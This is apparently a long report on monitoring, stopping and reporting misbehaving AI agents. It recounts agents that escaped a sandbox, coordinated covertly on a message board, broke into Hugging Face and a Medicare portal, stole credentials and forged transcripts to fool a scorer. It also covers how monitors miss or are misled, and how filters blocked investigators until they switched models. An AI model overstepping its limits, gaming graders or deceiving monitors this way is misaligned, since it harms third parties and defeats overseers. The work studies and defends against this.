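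Another outside firm, Trajectory Labs, tested 72 prompt-injection scenarios ten times each. No attack succeeded against three recent Claude models running in auto mode, while 5.83% succeeded against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with auto-review. Anthropic commissioned the test, and OpenAI had released a newer version of auto-review by the time the results came out. The comparison is also weak evidence of how well auto mode itself works, because only 0.09% of the attacks succeeded against the Claude models without a monitor. Auto-review had more attacks to stop, since 19.03% succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol without it.

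Evidence from real use is harder to interpret. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% in auto mode. But users chose their own mode, perhaps for different kinds of work, and a model graded the sessions.

Codex normally runs in a sandbox, where it can edit certain files but cannot use the internet. When it needs to do something outside the sandbox, it asks for permission. Under auto-review, a separate agent grants or refuses permission after considering the user's request, the security policy and the action's likely effect. Trębacz and colleagues illustrate this with 10,000 actions. Codex carries out 9,280 inside the sandbox without review. Auto-review approves 713 of the remaining 720 and refuses 7. After four of the refusals, Codex finds a safer way to continue,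 and after the other three it stops to ask the user.

The seven refusals are about 1% of the requests reviewed but 0.07% of all the actions, so anyone comparing two monitors has to check the denominator of each percentage. The 0.9% in the table counts refusals of requests that users had approved. Users approve some requests they should refuse, so this figure is not strictly a false-alarm rate.

The 0.7% miss rate for injected text covers attacks that run an outsider's code, steal secrets or upload data. When Trębacz and colleagues include attacks that delete or tamper with data, auto-review misses 9.8%, mostly because it rated them not serious enough to block. They say their researchers often agreed with those ratings. They also found that testers could sometimes mislead auto-review, and warn against treating it as a guarantee.

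According to *Auto-review*, part of OpenAI's Codex documentation, the monitor has nothing to review if someone has set Codex never to ask for approval. A company that relies on auto-review should therefore lock the approval setting centrally.

### OpenAI's monitor for its own agents

The Hugging Face attack began in cybersecurity evaluations for which OpenAI had not switched on its monitors for misaligned behaviour, according to Diario TI's *OpenAI* (2026). OpenAI has since expanded its internal monitoring. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) sets out four automated layers, and the later ones use more computing power:

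1. Small classifiers called activation probes look for worrying patterns in the model's internal activity. A random 5% of what they pass goes to the next layer anyway.
2. A reviewer model reads the agent's recent conversation, reasoning and tool use.
3. An investigating agent reconstructs what happened from the full history and can run code to examine the evidence.
4. For sensitive work, an automated investigation compares the agent's record with network records before deciding whether to alert a person.

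OpenAI's internal Codex traffic skips the probes and goes straight to the reviewer model. OpenAI says it monitors all of this traffic, along with every reinforcement learning run, every evaluation and every environment with tools for models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) says the monitoring covers all internal deployments that use tools.

Two outside AI safety organisations, METR and Redwood Research, tested an earlier version of the system between 21 July and 11 August. According to Diario TI, they found that about 10% of the Codex traffic OpenAI meant to monitor may have gone unreviewed between May and July. OpenAI says it has fixed most of the flaws they found. Such gaps lower the real detection rate, so a monitor that detects 80% of the harmful actions it reads, but reads only 90% of the traffic, detects 72% overall.

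OpenAI's figures on delay are encouraging but come from a few cases. In September, a model in training reached the internet from an environment that was supposed to be sealed. The monitor flagged it within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. When OpenAI replayed the record of the Hugging Face attack, the new system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the point where the agents first escaped, more than 30 hours before they broke into Hugging Face.

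No one has published an independent check of the replay, as Diario TI points out. The replay is also an easy test, because OpenAI improved the system in response to the attack being replayed. Outside the training of OpenAI's most advanced models, alerts reach people only during working hours, and Diario TI reports that they are switched off for internal Codex traffic. A reviewer model may therefore read everything OpenAI's coding agents do without anyone promptly learning what it finds.

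### How to keep the monitor honest

The purchasing company cannot rely on Anthropic's or OpenAI's error rates, because they come from programming. It needs tests of its own.

The company can test the monitor with planted harmful events, as it does with its human reviewers, by altering copies of past records and running them through the monitor without carrying out the actions. If the monitor flags 80 of 100, its true detection rate on such cases is probably between 71% and 87%. A monitor can also judge 1,000 planted cases overnight, which a person could not do without tiring. If it flagged 80% of those, the range would narrow to roughly 77% to 82%. The cases must be varied, because 1,000 versions of one trick would show only how well the monitor detects that trick. The company should also hide some of the cases from whoever adjusts the monitor, as Apollo did.

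Testing with altered records does not show whether live traffic reaches the monitor, so some tests should go through the real gateway. OpenAI is adding tripwires, decoys that set off an alert, and automated probes that regularly test whether its controls work. The purchasing company could create a false supplier file that no task requires. An alert would mean that an agent had opened the file. If a test opened it and no alert followed, the monitoring would have a fault.

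Live tests of how an agent behaves go out of date. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* explains that newer models are better at spotting artificial data, so a newer model may recognise a test that fooled an older one. An agent that recognises a test may behave differently from usual. Replaying altered records avoids this problem for the agent because it has already acted, but the monitor's own model might still treat an artificial case differently.

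Planted events cover only the kinds of harm that someone thought of. People can find other kinds by reading random samples. In the example, the monitor misses one harmful action a day among about 990 consequential calls that it does not flag. If staff read 50 of these calls at random each day, they have about a 5% chance of drawing the harmful one, and about a 64% chance of drawing at least one over 20 working days. Their chance of detecting one is lower, because they may not recognise it. At a minute per call, the reading takes 50 minutes a day.

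The company should repeat the tests whenever the model inside the agent or the monitor changes. A new agent may work in longer chains or describe its calls differently, and a new monitor may flag different actions. Before releasing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI simulated more than 54,000 internal Codex tasks and found about half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour as with GPT-5.6 Sol. Such a fall can mean that the agent behaves better or that the monitor detects less. Planted events help distinguish the two because the testers know how many cases are harmful.

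Finally, someone other than the agent's maker should do some of the monitoring, because a maker wants its product to look safe and rarely interrupt people. The maker's own monitoring is still useful, since only the model's maker is likely to have access to the model's internal activity and perhaps its full reasoning. The purchasing company could use the agent's built-in monitor and run a separate one at its own gateway. The second monitor would cover agents from every provider, but the company would have to pay for it and let another system read its data.

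### Whether one model can watch another

Auto mode uses one Claude model to monitor another, and the vendor Backslash Security asks whether that is a sound basis for trust. Two models from the same company may have learned from much of the same data. They could then misread the same request or accept the same false claim, and the monitor would approve many of the other model's mistakes.

Anthropic's own results give the objection some support. In the monitor's typical miss, the agent treated a vague request as permission for a drastic action, and the monitor made the same mistake.

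One reply is that the two models have different jobs. Trębacz and colleagues argue that an agent under pressure to finish its task tends to treat an approval requirement as an obstacle, whereas the reviewer only has to decide whether the action should go ahead. The models can also receive different information. Auto mode's monitor never reads a web page that misled the agent, so the page's text cannot mislead it directly. But both models read the same user request, so neither difference helps much when both misunderstand what the user wanted.

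Another reply is that people are worse than the monitor at catching dangerous commands. In Anthropic's test with paid testers, auto mode blocked 800 dangerous commands that the testers approved, and the testers refused only 6 that auto mode allowed. But the researchers wrote those commands, so the result shows that the monitor recognises plainly dangerous ones and is weak evidence of whether it would notice a mistake Claude was inclined to make.

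A company can measure how much two monitors' mistakes overlap by testing both on the same planted events. Suppose one monitor comes from the agent's maker and the other from another firm, and each misses 20 of 100 events. If their mistakes are unrelated, about 4 events will get past both, and the pair will detect about 96%. If both miss the same 20, the second monitor will catch nothing new. The pair may also raise up to about 10 false alarms a day on the consequential calls, instead of 5.

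The same comparison can include the agent. The company can collect cases in which its agent actually overstepped and check whether a monitor built on the agent's own model misses more of them than one built on a different model. If it does, the company has a good reason to pay for the different one. A model from another firm may still share some weaknesses, because AI companies train on much of the same public text. The spending cap and the recipient list don't have this problem because neither has to interpret text.

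## Getting from an alert to a stopped agent

Weeks before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, a security tool raised an alert about their behaviour. Staff traced the alert to the right agents but let them carry on.

Most of what follows about OpenAI's decisions comes from the company's own account, OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026). Times are in UTC.

### What OpenAI knew before the attack

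The agents had no direct internet access, but they could install software from an internal package store. In May, agents in training began leaving each other notes there. On 12 May, one agent left a note asking for a missing file, and agents that found the note added their own. By 26 May, some had used a flaw in the store to reach the internet.

Around that date, an internal team at OpenAI noticed the message board and the forbidden internet access. That team, or whoever ran the training, could presumably have paused the work. The leaders responsible for incident response still did not know about the message board in early July.

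On 26 June, agents taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit security flaws, gave themselves administrator access to the package store. The next day, a security tool flagged suspicious probing of the research network. The on-call staff traced it to the ExploitGym run and saw that the agents were using the store as a message board and as a route into the network. The staff could have had the run stopped, but advised that this was not required.

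OpenAI's report does not explain that advice. A test of hacking skill produces alarming traffic even when it goes well, so the staff may have taken the alert as a normal part of the test. But they had also found agents communicating and moving through the network in ways the test did not allow.

The agents kept their access for another eight days. Late on 4 July their activity overloaded the store and it failed. On 5 July the staff investigating the failure found the break-in, took the store offline, saved its contents and revoked the agents' credentials. They then rebuilt the store and closed the flaw that had given the agents administrator access. Three attempts to reach outside addresses through the rebuilt store failed on 6 July, and the cybersecurity tests resumed on 7 July.

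OpenAI therefore restarted the tests knowing that agents had broken into the store, but its incident leaders did not yet understand that the agents were cooperating. Agents reached the internet again just after midnight on 8 July and had a new message board by that afternoon.

### How Hugging Face found the intrusion

On 10 July an agent found 14 working Hugging Face credentials in a public dataset on the company's site. The account holders or Hugging Face could have cancelled the credentials if they had noticed them. Early on Saturday 11 July, agents tricked a Hugging Face server into revealing secrets, and that afternoon they began running their own commands. In less than 13 hours they went from controlling one process to administrator access in several parts of the company's systems.

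Nobody at OpenAI knew about the attack when many of the agents, including its main coordinators, stopped at once at about 01:30 on 12 July. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) suggests that some outside process ended them, but METR could not establish why. On 13 July Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents. It also contacted Modal, a cloud company, because the agents were working from a Modal customer's account.

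Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (16 July 2026) describes how the company found the attack. The company already used a language model to sort security signals from everyday noise, and several signals together exposed the intrusion. Hugging Face then had AI agents read a log of more than 17,000 events, reconstruct the timeline, list the credentials the attackers had touched and separate real damage from decoys. This took hours instead of the days the company would normally expect.

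Hugging Face first tried this analysis with leading commercial models, which meant sending them real attack commands. The providers' safety filters blocked the requests because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2, a model that anyone can download, and ran it on its own computers. Running it there also kept the stolen credentials in the log from leaving the company.

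METR's investigators ran into similar filters when they used an OpenAI model to study the attack, and OpenAI then gave them a version without them. Hugging Face advises companies to have a suitable model tested and ready before an incident. The purchasing company probably has no computers that could run such a model, but it can ask whether its security firm has one and try that model on a sample log.

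### The days before anyone made the link

When Hugging Face disclosed the attack, it knew that AI agents were responsible but not whose they were. The next day, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the intrusion had affected OpenAI's data.

OpenAI's agents were meanwhile attacking OpenAI itself. At 12:03 on 19 July, a security tool flagged unusual use of the package store's credentials. At 14:43, agents were reading 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the sensors of OpenAI's security monitoring tool. Responders began stopping the ExploitGym runs at 17:37.

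On 20 July, OpenAI's staff found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored on an outside service, and contacted Hugging Face. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials and had found the address of OpenAI's package store in its own investigation. OpenAI (2026) announced its agents' involvement on 21 July. If Hugging Face already had that address on 17 July, the two companies could have made the link then by comparing suspicious addresses.

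| Signal at OpenAI | First action that stopped the activity | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| Staff see the message board and forbidden internet access, about 26 May | Store taken offline, 5 July | About 40 days |
| Alert about network probing, 27 June | Store taken offline, 5 July | 8 days |
| Alert about credentials, 12:03 on 19 July | First runs stopped, 17:37 on 19 July | 5 hours 34 minutes |

Even the last of these actions was only a partial stop. An agent had created an administrator account at 16:48 on 19 July, and responders did not delete it until 00:55 the next morning. OpenAI reported that all work with the main model's family had been shut down by 23 July, but it found another version still running on 29 July.

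Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* describes the earlier signals as warnings that OpenAI missed or did not act on. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, concludes that OpenAI's monitoring was inadequate. That is fair for the days of the attack, when no alert reached anyone at OpenAI. But in June the monitoring worked, and the decision afterwards was wrong. OpenAI concedes that, with hindsight, some of the early signals could have led it to respond earlier.

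### OpenAI's 30-minute rules

OpenAI has since set two time limits. Its monitors of agents' reasoning and actions should notify security and research staff within 30 minutes of detecting something worrying. The most serious alerts page someone at any hour. If the people paged cannot establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

The second rule now requires staff to show that an alert is false if they want to let a run continue. On 27 June, the on-call staff could let the run continue because they saw no need to stop it. They could not have shown that the alert was false, because it was true. The new rule would have helped only if the alert had been serious enough to page them. It also may not have covered this alert, which came from a network security tool, because OpenAI describes the 30-minute rules in connection with the monitors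 that read agents' reasoning.

The two limits together do not guarantee that an agent will be stopped within an hour. The first is a goal, and the time runs from when a monitor detects the problem, which may be long after the first harmful action. The second depends on people following it. OpenAI says it is still building software that would end a test if nobody answers the page. It is also still working out which behaviour requires escalation and who may order a pause.

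OpenAI claims that its current monitoring would have paged staff more than a day before the breach, but staff would still have had to stop the run. They had received a correct alert two weeks earlier and had not stopped it.

### What METR could check

METR sent two of its staff to OpenAI's offices for a total of six days, together with a researcher from Redwood Research. They studied the contents of the message board and about 1,300 transcripts, which included the agents' reasoning.

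They found that within hours of setting up the board, the agents had worked out how to generate the ExploitGym answers. The agents wrongly believed that an automated scorer would check how they had found the answers, and they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how to fool the scorer. METR attributes about 95% of the agents involved to a research model that OpenAI had built for internal use, and the rest to GPT-5.6 Sol.

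The attack also spread quickly. More than 90% of the 533 agents already using the board joined in. About 20% were taking part early on 11 July, when an agent confirmed that it could read Hugging Face's files, and most of the rest had joined by the afternoon. Stopping the first few agents that morning might have prevented much of the attack, although others could have used the messages on the board to repeat their discovery.

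The investigation had important limits. OpenAI chose the dates it covered and could remove non-public information from the report. METR says OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions, except where the report notes it. METR took no payment, but it used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models.

METR could not run the main model involved. There was far too much text for three people to read, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the attack. METR warns that Sol often accepted the point of view of the agents it was studying. In one case, an agent had submitted a malicious change to Hugging Face's code under an innocent description, and Sol's summary did not make the deception clear.

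In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Greenblatt (2026) says the agreement excluded OpenAI's safeguards and its handling of the incident. METR's findings are good evidence of what the agents did, but they cannot show why staff let the June run continue or who approved the July restart. OpenAI's report is the only source on those questions, though OpenAI says that outside advisers, including the security company CrowdStrike, helped validate the report's key findings.

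Forlini points out that OpenAI did not publish the exact prompt it gave the agents. According to METR, the instructions made clear that an agent should use only one specified flaw, so the agents were not following a vague request too eagerly. The missing record of the 27 June decision would be more useful to anyone designing a response procedure, including what the staff knew and whether they believed they had the authority to stop the run.

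### Keeping records that an agent cannot rewrite

The agents expected a scorer to read their transcripts, so they tried to falsify the transcripts. METR found false tool-call results in at least 96 transcripts, or about 7%, all of them small tests. In one, an agent appears to run a command that should print "REAL" and then pause. The transcript instead shows "SPOOFTEST" with no pause, because the agent had secretly run something else.

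OpenAI says that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors see. That is hard to reconcile with METR's finding, unless OpenAI means that the agents never edited the stored logs. The agents had tampered with the software that ran their commands, so false results could enter the logs as they were written, and protecting the stored logs would not have prevented that.

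Some agents also edited or deleted log files on their own machines, but the transcripts METR read did not depend on those files. METR found no case of an agent changing a stored transcript afterwards, though it could not rule this out. In October, METR argued that companies should treat the tools they use to observe AI systems as critical to security.

The purchasing company can apply this at its gateway:

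1. The gateway, which runs on a different machine from the agents, records each call before passing it on and records the outside service's reply before the agent receives it.
2. It sends each entry to a separate store that accepts new entries but does not let the gateway change old ones. The agents have no access to the store, and its administrator password is not kept with the credentials they use.
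3. Each entry includes a fingerprint of the one before it, so that a later change is detectable.
4. Staff regularly compare the log with records from outside the company, such as bank statements and sellers' confirmations.

For the third step, the gateway calculates the fingerprint of entry *i* as *h*ᵢ = *H*(*e*ᵢ, *h*ᵢ₋₁), where *e*ᵢ is the entry, *h*ᵢ₋₁ is the previous fingerprint and *H* is a hash function. If someone changes an entry, its fingerprint and every later one stop matching. An intruder who controls the store could recalculate them all, so the company should send the latest fingerprint to an outside party, such as its auditor, every hour. The recalculated chain would then not match the auditor's copies.

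This makes the log tamper-evident, meaning that it reveals changes but does not prevent them. It also cannot show that an entry was true when the gateway wrote it, which is why the fourth step matters. If the log shows a payment of 460 dollars and the bank shows 4,600, one of the records is wrong.

### Who may stop an agent, and what happens if nobody answers

The company should name one person for each shift who can stop any agent without asking permission. That person needs a working control, a phone that rings for serious alerts, and a written assurance that nobody will blame them for a reasonable stop that turns out to be unnecessary. At Knight Capital, nobody acted on 97 automated e-mails because nobody had the job of reading them.

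Other staff should be able to pause an agent too. A site manager who sees an order for 400 boxes of gloves should not have to find the duty officer before pausing the agent. But only the duty officer should be able to restart it, and only with the agreement of someone who understands the fault.

A serious alert from the monitor should stop the agent by default. The gateway immediately holds the agent's consequential actions but still lets it look things up. If the duty officer establishes that the alert is false, the gateway lets the actions go ahead. If nobody answers within 15 minutes, it cancels them and revokes the agent's credentials. If several agents trigger the same alert, the gateway extends the hold to all agents, since they may have read the same injected text or be passing it to each other.

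This causes the company little disruption. The example monitor raises about five false alarms a day on consequential calls, so even if each one delayed an agent for 30 minutes, the delays would total two and a half hours a day across all sites. A manager who needs gloves urgently can order them by hand. The default would be wrong for an agent that is dangerous to stop suddenly, such as one that controls the cooling in a medicine store. Such an agent needs a simple backup, such as a fixed temperature setting, that takes over when the agent stops.

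In OpenAI's data, 93% of the ExploitGym tasks that agents discussed on the message board were among the 198, out of 898, that no model had ever solved. Agents were more likely to join the board the longer they could work. The purchasing company could therefore also end a run automatically after, say, two hours or three refused actions, and ask the manager whether the task is possible.

Restarting an agent should require stronger evidence than stopping it. Before restarting an agent, someone should be able to explain how the harmful action happened, show that the fix prevents it, and account for every related alert. OpenAI could have met the first two conditions for the original break-in on 7 July, but meeting the third would have required someone to ask what the agents had been writing on the message board.

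### How much an agent can do before it stops

Time to stop is the time it takes to detect a harmful action, notify someone, decide what to do, and cut the agent off. A company can measure each step in a drill. Suppose it plants a harmless test alert at 3 a.m. on a Sunday. The monitor flags it after 2 minutes, and the duty officer's phone rings a minute later. The officer takes 9 minutes to log in, 10 to decide, and 3 to shut off access. The time to stop is 25 minutes, and the officer's steps take 22 of them. A gateway that holds the agent's actions while the officer responds would therefore help more than a faster monitor, which could save at most 2 minutes.

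The company's agents take 1,000 consequential actions a day, an average of about 42 an hour. A weekend with no staff, from six on Friday evening to nine on Monday morning, lasts 63 hours. The second column of the table uses the average hourly rate. The third uses the maximum rate that the gateway's caps allow, which is 200 actions an hour in total.

| Time to stop | Consequential actions at the usual pace | At the rate caps |
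|---|---|---|
| 25 minutes | 17 | 83 |
| 1 hour | 42 | 200 |
| 5 hours 34 minutes, the delay at OpenAI on 19 July | 232 | 1,113 |
| 63 hours | 2,625 | 12,600 |

These figures include everything the agents do, most of which may be harmless. If a single agent has gone wrong, far fewer actions will be harmful, but the number will be closer to the full figure if all the agents have read the same poisoned catalogue.

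At the usual pace, the 42 actions in an hour would include about 13 payments worth some 3,100 dollars. Over the weekend, the agent would make nearly 800 payments worth about 197,000 dollars. The lower spending cap outside working hours, 1,000 dollars an hour, would limit the weekend total to 63,000 dollars, but it would not stop roughly 1,000 messages, any of which might contain the company's order history.

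Weekends need particular attention because agents keep running and a human attacker may deliberately choose one. The attack on Hugging Face began on a Saturday, and the company has since changed its alerts so that a serious one pages a responder within minutes on any day. OpenAI's alerts of 27 June, 5 July and 19 July also fell on weekends.

A business that buys gloves may not be able to justify paying someone to be on call all weekend. It can instead close the gateway to consequential actions on Friday evening and let the agents prepare orders for Monday. This only delays purchases by two or three days, and few sellers would have shipped them before Monday anyway.

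### Cutting off access and undoing the effects

Stopping the model does not necessarily stop what it has started. An agent may have scheduled a payment for midnight, asked another firm's agent to place an order, or created an account that works without it. The company should first cut access at the gateway, then cancel everything the agent has left pending.

After revoking the agent's own token, the duty officer also has to cancel the refresh tokens that could renew it, delete any accounts the agent created, and replace every password or key it could have read, even if the log does not show that it used them. OpenAI's responders removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had made. If the agent could have reached the signing key, which the company's server uses to issue tokens, the company must replace that too, because whoever holds the key can make new tokens faster than anyone can cancel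 the old ones. On 19 July, agents in a separate test at OpenAI found a signing key that earlier agents had left behind and used it to give themselves new administrator access.

Staff should copy anything before they delete it. OpenAI kept the contents of its package store when it took the store offline on 5 July. The purchasing company will similarly need the false invoice, the injected text and the log to find out what happened.

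Many of the effects will be at other companies, which have to help undo them. The duty officer needs a list of contacts and an order in which to call them:

- The bank or card issuer comes first, because it may still be able to stop or recall a payment, and the chance falls by the hour.
- Sellers can cancel orders that they have not yet shipped.
- Anyone who received confidential files by mistake can delete them, though the company cannot verify that they have, and should assume that a dishonest recipient will not.
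- Any company whose systems the agent entered without permission needs the times, the addresses the agent used and the credentials involved, so that it can search its own logs.

The last call is the hardest to make because it may amount to admitting liability, but it could also help the other company most. Hugging Face had to rebuild machines and replace credentials while it did not yet know who had attacked it. Laws and contracts may also require a report, but they allow days to make it, and a company that waits until the deadline leaves the other company to work out alone which credentials are no longer safe.

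## Reporting incidents and letting outsiders check the monitoring

OpenAI told the Australian government that one of its agents had broken into a government website about four weeks after learning of the break-in. The agent was assigned to research medical spending and ran on an unreleased model without the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public products. On 18 June 2026 (19 June in Australia), after failing to get non-public data from another health agency, it turned to a portal that publishes statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance.

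The agent found that the portal's server would carry out instructions that anyone could send through a public page without an account or password. It read parts of program files and settings, obtained a list of files and created a small test file. OpenAI said it found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs the events from almost 100 pages of e-mails and text messages that the government released on 23 November.

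| Australian time | Event |
|---|---|
| 19 June, about 4 to 5 a.m. | The agent breaks into the portal |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team records the breach |
| 10 September, 2:42 a.m. | OpenAI e-mails Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare |
| 11 September, 2:12 p.m. | The agency's security staff find the e-mail |
| 15 September, 6 p.m. | The agency takes the portal offline |
| 19 September | The Prime Minister's office hears of the breach |
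| 24 September | The government announces it |

OpenAI discovered the breach only because, after the attack on Hugging Face, it searched the records of billions of past training and evaluation runs. The government's systems had not detected the breach. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said the investigation would examine why, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026).

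OpenAI was responsible for only part of the delay. Its e-mail went to an inbox for tip-offs from the public, where nobody read it for almost 36 hours. The portal stayed online for more than five days after the e-mail arrived, while staff confirmed the flaw and rated the incident "low" in impact. A legal deadline for the sender would not have shortened the delay after the e-mail arrived. A company that may receive such a warning needs an address that somebody reads at weekends, as it does for its own alerts.

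### What OpenAI told parliament, and what Australia has decided

OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised at a parliamentary hearing in Sydney on 6 October. He said OpenAI had waited to understand more of the facts, but had since learned that it is better to give notice "even with partial information", according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. He also agreed that the breach might never have come to light without OpenAI's e-mail. By then OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations worldwide of incidents involving its agents.

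Kwon told the hearing that OpenAI now monitors training runs in real time and had warned New South Wales of another intrusion within 48 hours, according to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*. OpenAI also said it would support mandatory disclosure. Two days is a large improvement on 84 days, but it is a single case from a period when the company was under intense scrutiny.

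On 10 November the Australian government accepted all 18 recommendations of a review it had ordered after the breach. Australia does not yet require AI companies to report immediately when their models go rogue, though CNA's *Australia tightens AI oversight rules after OpenAI agent breached government website* reported that the country will. Recommendation 3, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026), is that the government "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting". The recommendations set no start date, according to EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026).

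The Australian government plans to legislate in 2027 and set up a regulator that could penalise companies for reporting incidents slowly or refusing independent checks of their models, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). It is also considering making it a crime for a developer to fail to take reasonable steps to prevent its model's harmful conduct. The full review has not been published.

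OpenAI is unlikely to face a penalty. The federal police told the inquiry that they had not opened an investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime, according to *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*, an article on the news aggregator HeadTopics.

Recommendation 4 suggests protecting developers who disclose incidents and near misses, because a company that reports promptly may be handing over evidence against itself. Australia already does something similar by limiting what the government may do with information that companies volunteer about cyberattacks. The protection should cover the report but leave the company liable for the carelessness that caused the incident. Otherwise, a company could avoid paying for the damage by reporting it promptly.

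### The deadlines that exist

Several laws in Europe and the United States already set deadlines for reporting incidents. Most of these deadlines start when the responsible organisation learns of the incident, so OpenAI's would have started no later than August.

| Law | Who reports | What triggers the duty | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber Resilience Act (CRA), Article 14 | Manufacturer | An exploited vulnerability or a severe incident in its product | Warning in 24 hours, notification in 72 hours, then a final report |
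| AI Act, Article 55 | Provider of the most powerful general-purpose models | A serious incident | Without undue delay |
| AI Act, Article 73 | Provider of a high-risk system | A serious incident | Usually 15 days at most |
| GDPR | Organisation responsible for the personal data | A breach that puts people at risk | 72 hours |
| NIS2 | Organisations in important sectors | A significant incident | 24 hours, 72 hours, then one month |
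| DORA | Financial firms | A major technology incident | 4 hours after rating it as major, and within 24 hours of learning of it |
| US states' breach-notification laws | Organisation that holds the data | Loss of certain personal information | Varies, 30 days in Washington state |
| California's SB 53 | Developers of the most powerful models | A critical safety incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |

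New York's RAISE Act will add a 72-hour deadline for large model developers from January 2027.

None of these laws clearly required OpenAI to tell Australia about the portal. Most were never meant to apply to an Australian website, but many of the same gaps would have existed if an identical break-in had happened at a French or Californian agency.

### When nobody meant to exploit a flaw

Article 14 of the CRA has the most useful design because a company can report before it understands what happened. The first warning can be brief, which addresses Kwon's reason for waiting. The final report is due within a month for a severe incident, or 14 days after a fix is available for an exploited vulnerability, according to the European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act*. If the CRA's warning deadlines had applied to OpenAI from 12 August, the early warning would have been due on 13 August and the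 fuller one on 15 August.

The reporting duty in the EU Cyber Resilience Act (CRA) falls on manufacturers and covers their own products, although NCSC Ireland's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026) says "all entities" must now report. OpenAI's research agent was not a product on the EU market, and the flaw was in the portal. In a similar European case, the duty would fall on whoever sold the portal's software, if anyone did. If an agency built the portal for itself, there would be no manufacturer under the CRA.

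The manufacturer might also be unsure whether the agent's behaviour counted as active exploitation. The CRA defines an "actively exploited vulnerability" as one that a malicious actor has exploited without the system owner's permission, according to cyberresilienceact.eu. The Medicare agent exploited a vulnerability without permission, but it was looking for statistics and nobody had told it to attack anything, so it is doubtful whether the agent or OpenAI was a malicious actor.

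The second trigger is a severe incident, meaning one that harms, or could harm, the product's ability to protect important data or functions, regardless of anyone's motive. A break-in that lets an agent run instructions on a server would probably meet that test, so a manufacturer that learns of one should report it as a severe incident without trying to settle what the agent intended.

For the purchasing company, much depends on how the harm came about. Suppose its agent is a desktop application that the CRA covers.

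- **Injected text makes the agent pay a false supplier.** The seller who planted the text is plainly malicious, and the CRA's definition of a vulnerability includes a "susceptibility" as well as a flaw. The agent provider probably has to give a warning within 24 hours of learning about it.
- **A thief uses a stolen token at a seller's website.** If the thief took the token from the provider's servers, the provider may have a severe incident to report. If the thief copied it from an employee's laptop, the product may have nothing wrong with it.
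- **The agent orders 400 boxes of gloves by itself.** Nobody attacked the product and its protections still work, so the CRA probably requires no report.

The company that uses the agent does not have to file a CRA report in any of these cases, but it can trigger the provider's reporting deadline. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard explains that a customer's complaint counts as knowledge, just as the manufacturer's own discovery does. The company should therefore report the harm to the provider in writing and keep proof of when it did so.

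The deadline for the final report works badly for prompt injection because it runs from the date when a fix is available, and there may never be a dependable one. A provider could send its first two reports on time and then wait indefinitely to explain what went wrong.

A deadline that starts when a company learns of an incident also gives it a reason not to look, because a company that monitors less will have less to report. Addleshaw Goddard notes that the CRA does not require manufacturers to search their older products for incidents. OpenAI chose to search and found the breach that embarrassed it. It said it was spending more than 500,000 dollars a day to review about 50 petabytes of records. Few companies would do that voluntarily, so a reporting law for agents should also require some monitoring.

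### When the model was never for sale

Article 55 of the AI Act comes closest to covering the developer of a rogue agent, because it requires providers of the most powerful models to report serious incidents to the AI Office. The code of practice that accompanies the Act suggests reporting a serious cybersecurity breach within five days. But The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* points out that these duties begin when a provider places a model on the market, and that the main model in the Hugging Face attack was internal.

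The same objection applies to the Medicare agent. It is weaker in the Hugging Face case, because some of those agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI has released. The AI Office could argue that the whole attack was a serious incident involving Sol too, but it would have to show how much the model contributed.

The gap is hard to defend because an internal model may have fewer safeguards than the public version, as the Medicare agent did, and the harm to a government whose server it enters does not depend on whether the model was for sale. A reporting duty based on what a model did outside its developer's systems would close the gap without requiring reports of every failed experiment.

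Article 73 would not help either. It covers high-risk systems, and a research agent looking up medical spending is probably not one. The EU has also postponed the rules for high-risk systems until December 2027 at the earliest. The Act limits "serious incidents" to harms such as death, serious damage to property, disruption of critical infrastructure and violations of fundamental rights. Discrimination by an agent that screens applicants could meet that definition, but a purchasing agent's leak of a price list almost certainly would not.

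California's SB 53 depends less on whether a model is on sale, but the incidents it covers are extreme. They include a loss of control that causes death or injury, and a model deceiving its developer in a way that makes a catastrophe materially more likely. An agent reading file names on a statistics portal is far less serious than either.

### When no personal data was taken

Every US state requires organisations to tell people when someone obtains certain personal information about them, such as a name with a bank account or social security number. The duty falls mainly on the organisation that holds the information, not on the intruder. In a case like Medicare's, the agency would have to notify people of a break-in it had failed to detect, while the company that knew about it might have no such duty.

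As far as anyone knows, the Medicare agent took no personal information. Services Australia told its minister in a briefing that the breach had no regulatory implications.

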